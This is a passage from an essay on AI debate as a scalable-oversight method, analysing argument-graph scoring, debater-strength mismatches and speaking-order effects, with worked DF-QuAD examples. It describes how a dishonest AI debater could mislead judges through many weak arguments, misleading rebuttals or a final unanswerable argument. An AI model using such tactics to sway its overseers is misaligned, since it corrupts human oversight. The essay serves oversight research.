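A smaller experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that judges would do better if style influenced them less, as it might with a graph. GPT-4 Turbo debaters could use quotes alone, arguments alone, or both. Judges were much more accurate with quotes alone than with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Writing freely evidently helped the debater with the wrong answer. However, a graph may drop the quotes, which helped judges most. The experiment also changed what debaters could write rather than how the judge received it, and did not test whether the effect varied with debater strength.

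A graph would probably affect the three common causes of error differently. It might help a judge who overlooks important evidence, but it cannot supply a quote that the debater never used. If the debater with the correct answer doesn't respond to an argument, the graph makes the omission more obvious, which could push the judge further towards the wrong verdict.

Changing what the judge reads may matter most when the judge is weak. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together, step by step, instead of debating. This improved results over debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but worsened them by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. The researchers suggest that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to choose between sophisticated opponents. An argument graph might help weak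 judges for a similar reason, although it leaves the disagreement unresolved.

Ignoring persuasiveness doesn't guarantee accuracy. GRASP's scores had almost no correlation with which side people found convincing, but nobody has shown that the correct side scores higher.

### More arguments and better rebuttals

A graph also leaves a stronger debater with other advantages. It can think of more arguments, and DF-QuAD rewards quantity. Suppose the bridge is in fact safe. The honest debater has one good argument, that an independent engineer examined every support and found no damage, with a score of 0.8. The opponent argues that the railings are rusty, that the bridge is sixty years old and that a similar bridge closed last year. Each of these scores 0.5. If the claim that the bridge is unsafe starts at 0.5, its final strength is:

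```
one weak supporter:     0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5)   = 0.35
two weak supporters:    0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.75)  = 0.475
three weak supporters:  0.5 + 0.5 × (0.875 − 0.8) = 0.5375
```

The good argument beats two weak ones but loses to three. If the good argument scores *a* and each weak one scores *s*, the weak side wins once its number of arguments exceeds ln(1 − *a*) / ln(1 − *s*). Even at a score of 0.2 each, eight weak arguments would beat the engineer's report.

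The honest debater can respond with a reply scored 0.6, which reduces one of the weak arguments from 0.5 to 0.2. One such reply produces a tie, so the honest debater needs two to win. A language model reading the graph doesn't have to add up arguments this way, but it might still favour the side with more of them.

One remedy is to limit the number of arguments. With a limit of two per side, the root claim stays at 0.475 and the verdict is correct. Khan and colleagues similarly limited each argument to 150 words after finding that their model judge favoured longer arguments. Limiting the number of arguments may do little harm in some settings. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between one round of debate and three, and Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo became a worse judge after the second round.

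But some true claims rest on many modest pieces of evidence, and a limit on the number of arguments would exclude some of them. It would also make the choice of arguments more important, which favours the stronger debater. Poor choice of quotes was the most common problem for debaters with the correct answer, so a tight limit could increase the effect of a mismatch in debater strength. Debaters could also evade the limit by packing several reasons into one argument, unless someone consistently splits the text into separate arguments.

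Another remedy is to merge duplicates. If the three weak arguments were paraphrases of one another, merging them would leave one argument scored 0.5 and lower the root claim's score to 0.35. This removes the reward for repetition, but the merging program must distinguish paraphrases from new reasons. A skilled debater could disguise a repeated point, and merging distinct arguments by mistake could discard real evidence. In this example, wrongly merging any two of three distinct arguments would reverse the verdict. Ng and colleagues found that merging similar arguments slightly lowered accuracy on average.

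Neither remedy stops a stronger debater from writing better rebuttals. If that debater attacks the engineer's report with a misleading but plausible argument scored 0.6, the report's strength falls from 0.8 to 0.32. One weak supporting argument then raises the root claim's strength to 0.59. The scores may also favour the more persuasive writer, or the more overconfident one if debaters score their own arguments.

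### The advantage of speaking last

Speaking order can give one debater an advantage even when the two are equally able. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In simultaneous debates, both sides wrote each round's arguments without seeing the other's. In sequential debates, the second debater could read and answer the first's argument in every round, including the last.

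The second debater won significantly more than half of the sequential debates in five of the six pairings of models. With 290 debates per pairing, the threshold for significance was a win rate of about 56%. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3 won 76% of those debates overall, and this difference in ability may have reduced the effect of speaking order. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not show whether speaking order made verdicts less accurate.

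Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates. Speaking order could still have a large effect on individual debates, because averaging over both orders can hide it. If a judge were right 80% of the time when the honest debater spoke second and 60% when it spoke first, average accuracy over the two orders would be 70%. Simultaneous debates could also average 70%, even though many sequential verdicts depended on who spoke last.

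A serialized graph also lists its arguments in an order, and some models are sensitive to that order. Researchers can shuffle the arguments, but the last reply keeps its advantage because no argument in the graph attacks it. In the original bridge debate, the last reply was that the load test had skipped the cracked supports. If the second debater could answer that engineers had tested those supports separately, and that answer scored 0.6, the strength of the root claim would fall from 0.76 to 0.63.

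Simultaneous rounds give both sides a final argument that the opponent can't answer, but a stronger debater can make better use of it, for instance by saving its most misleading argument for last. A rule against new arguments in the final round would limit this, but someone would have to decide when a rebuttal counts as a new argument.
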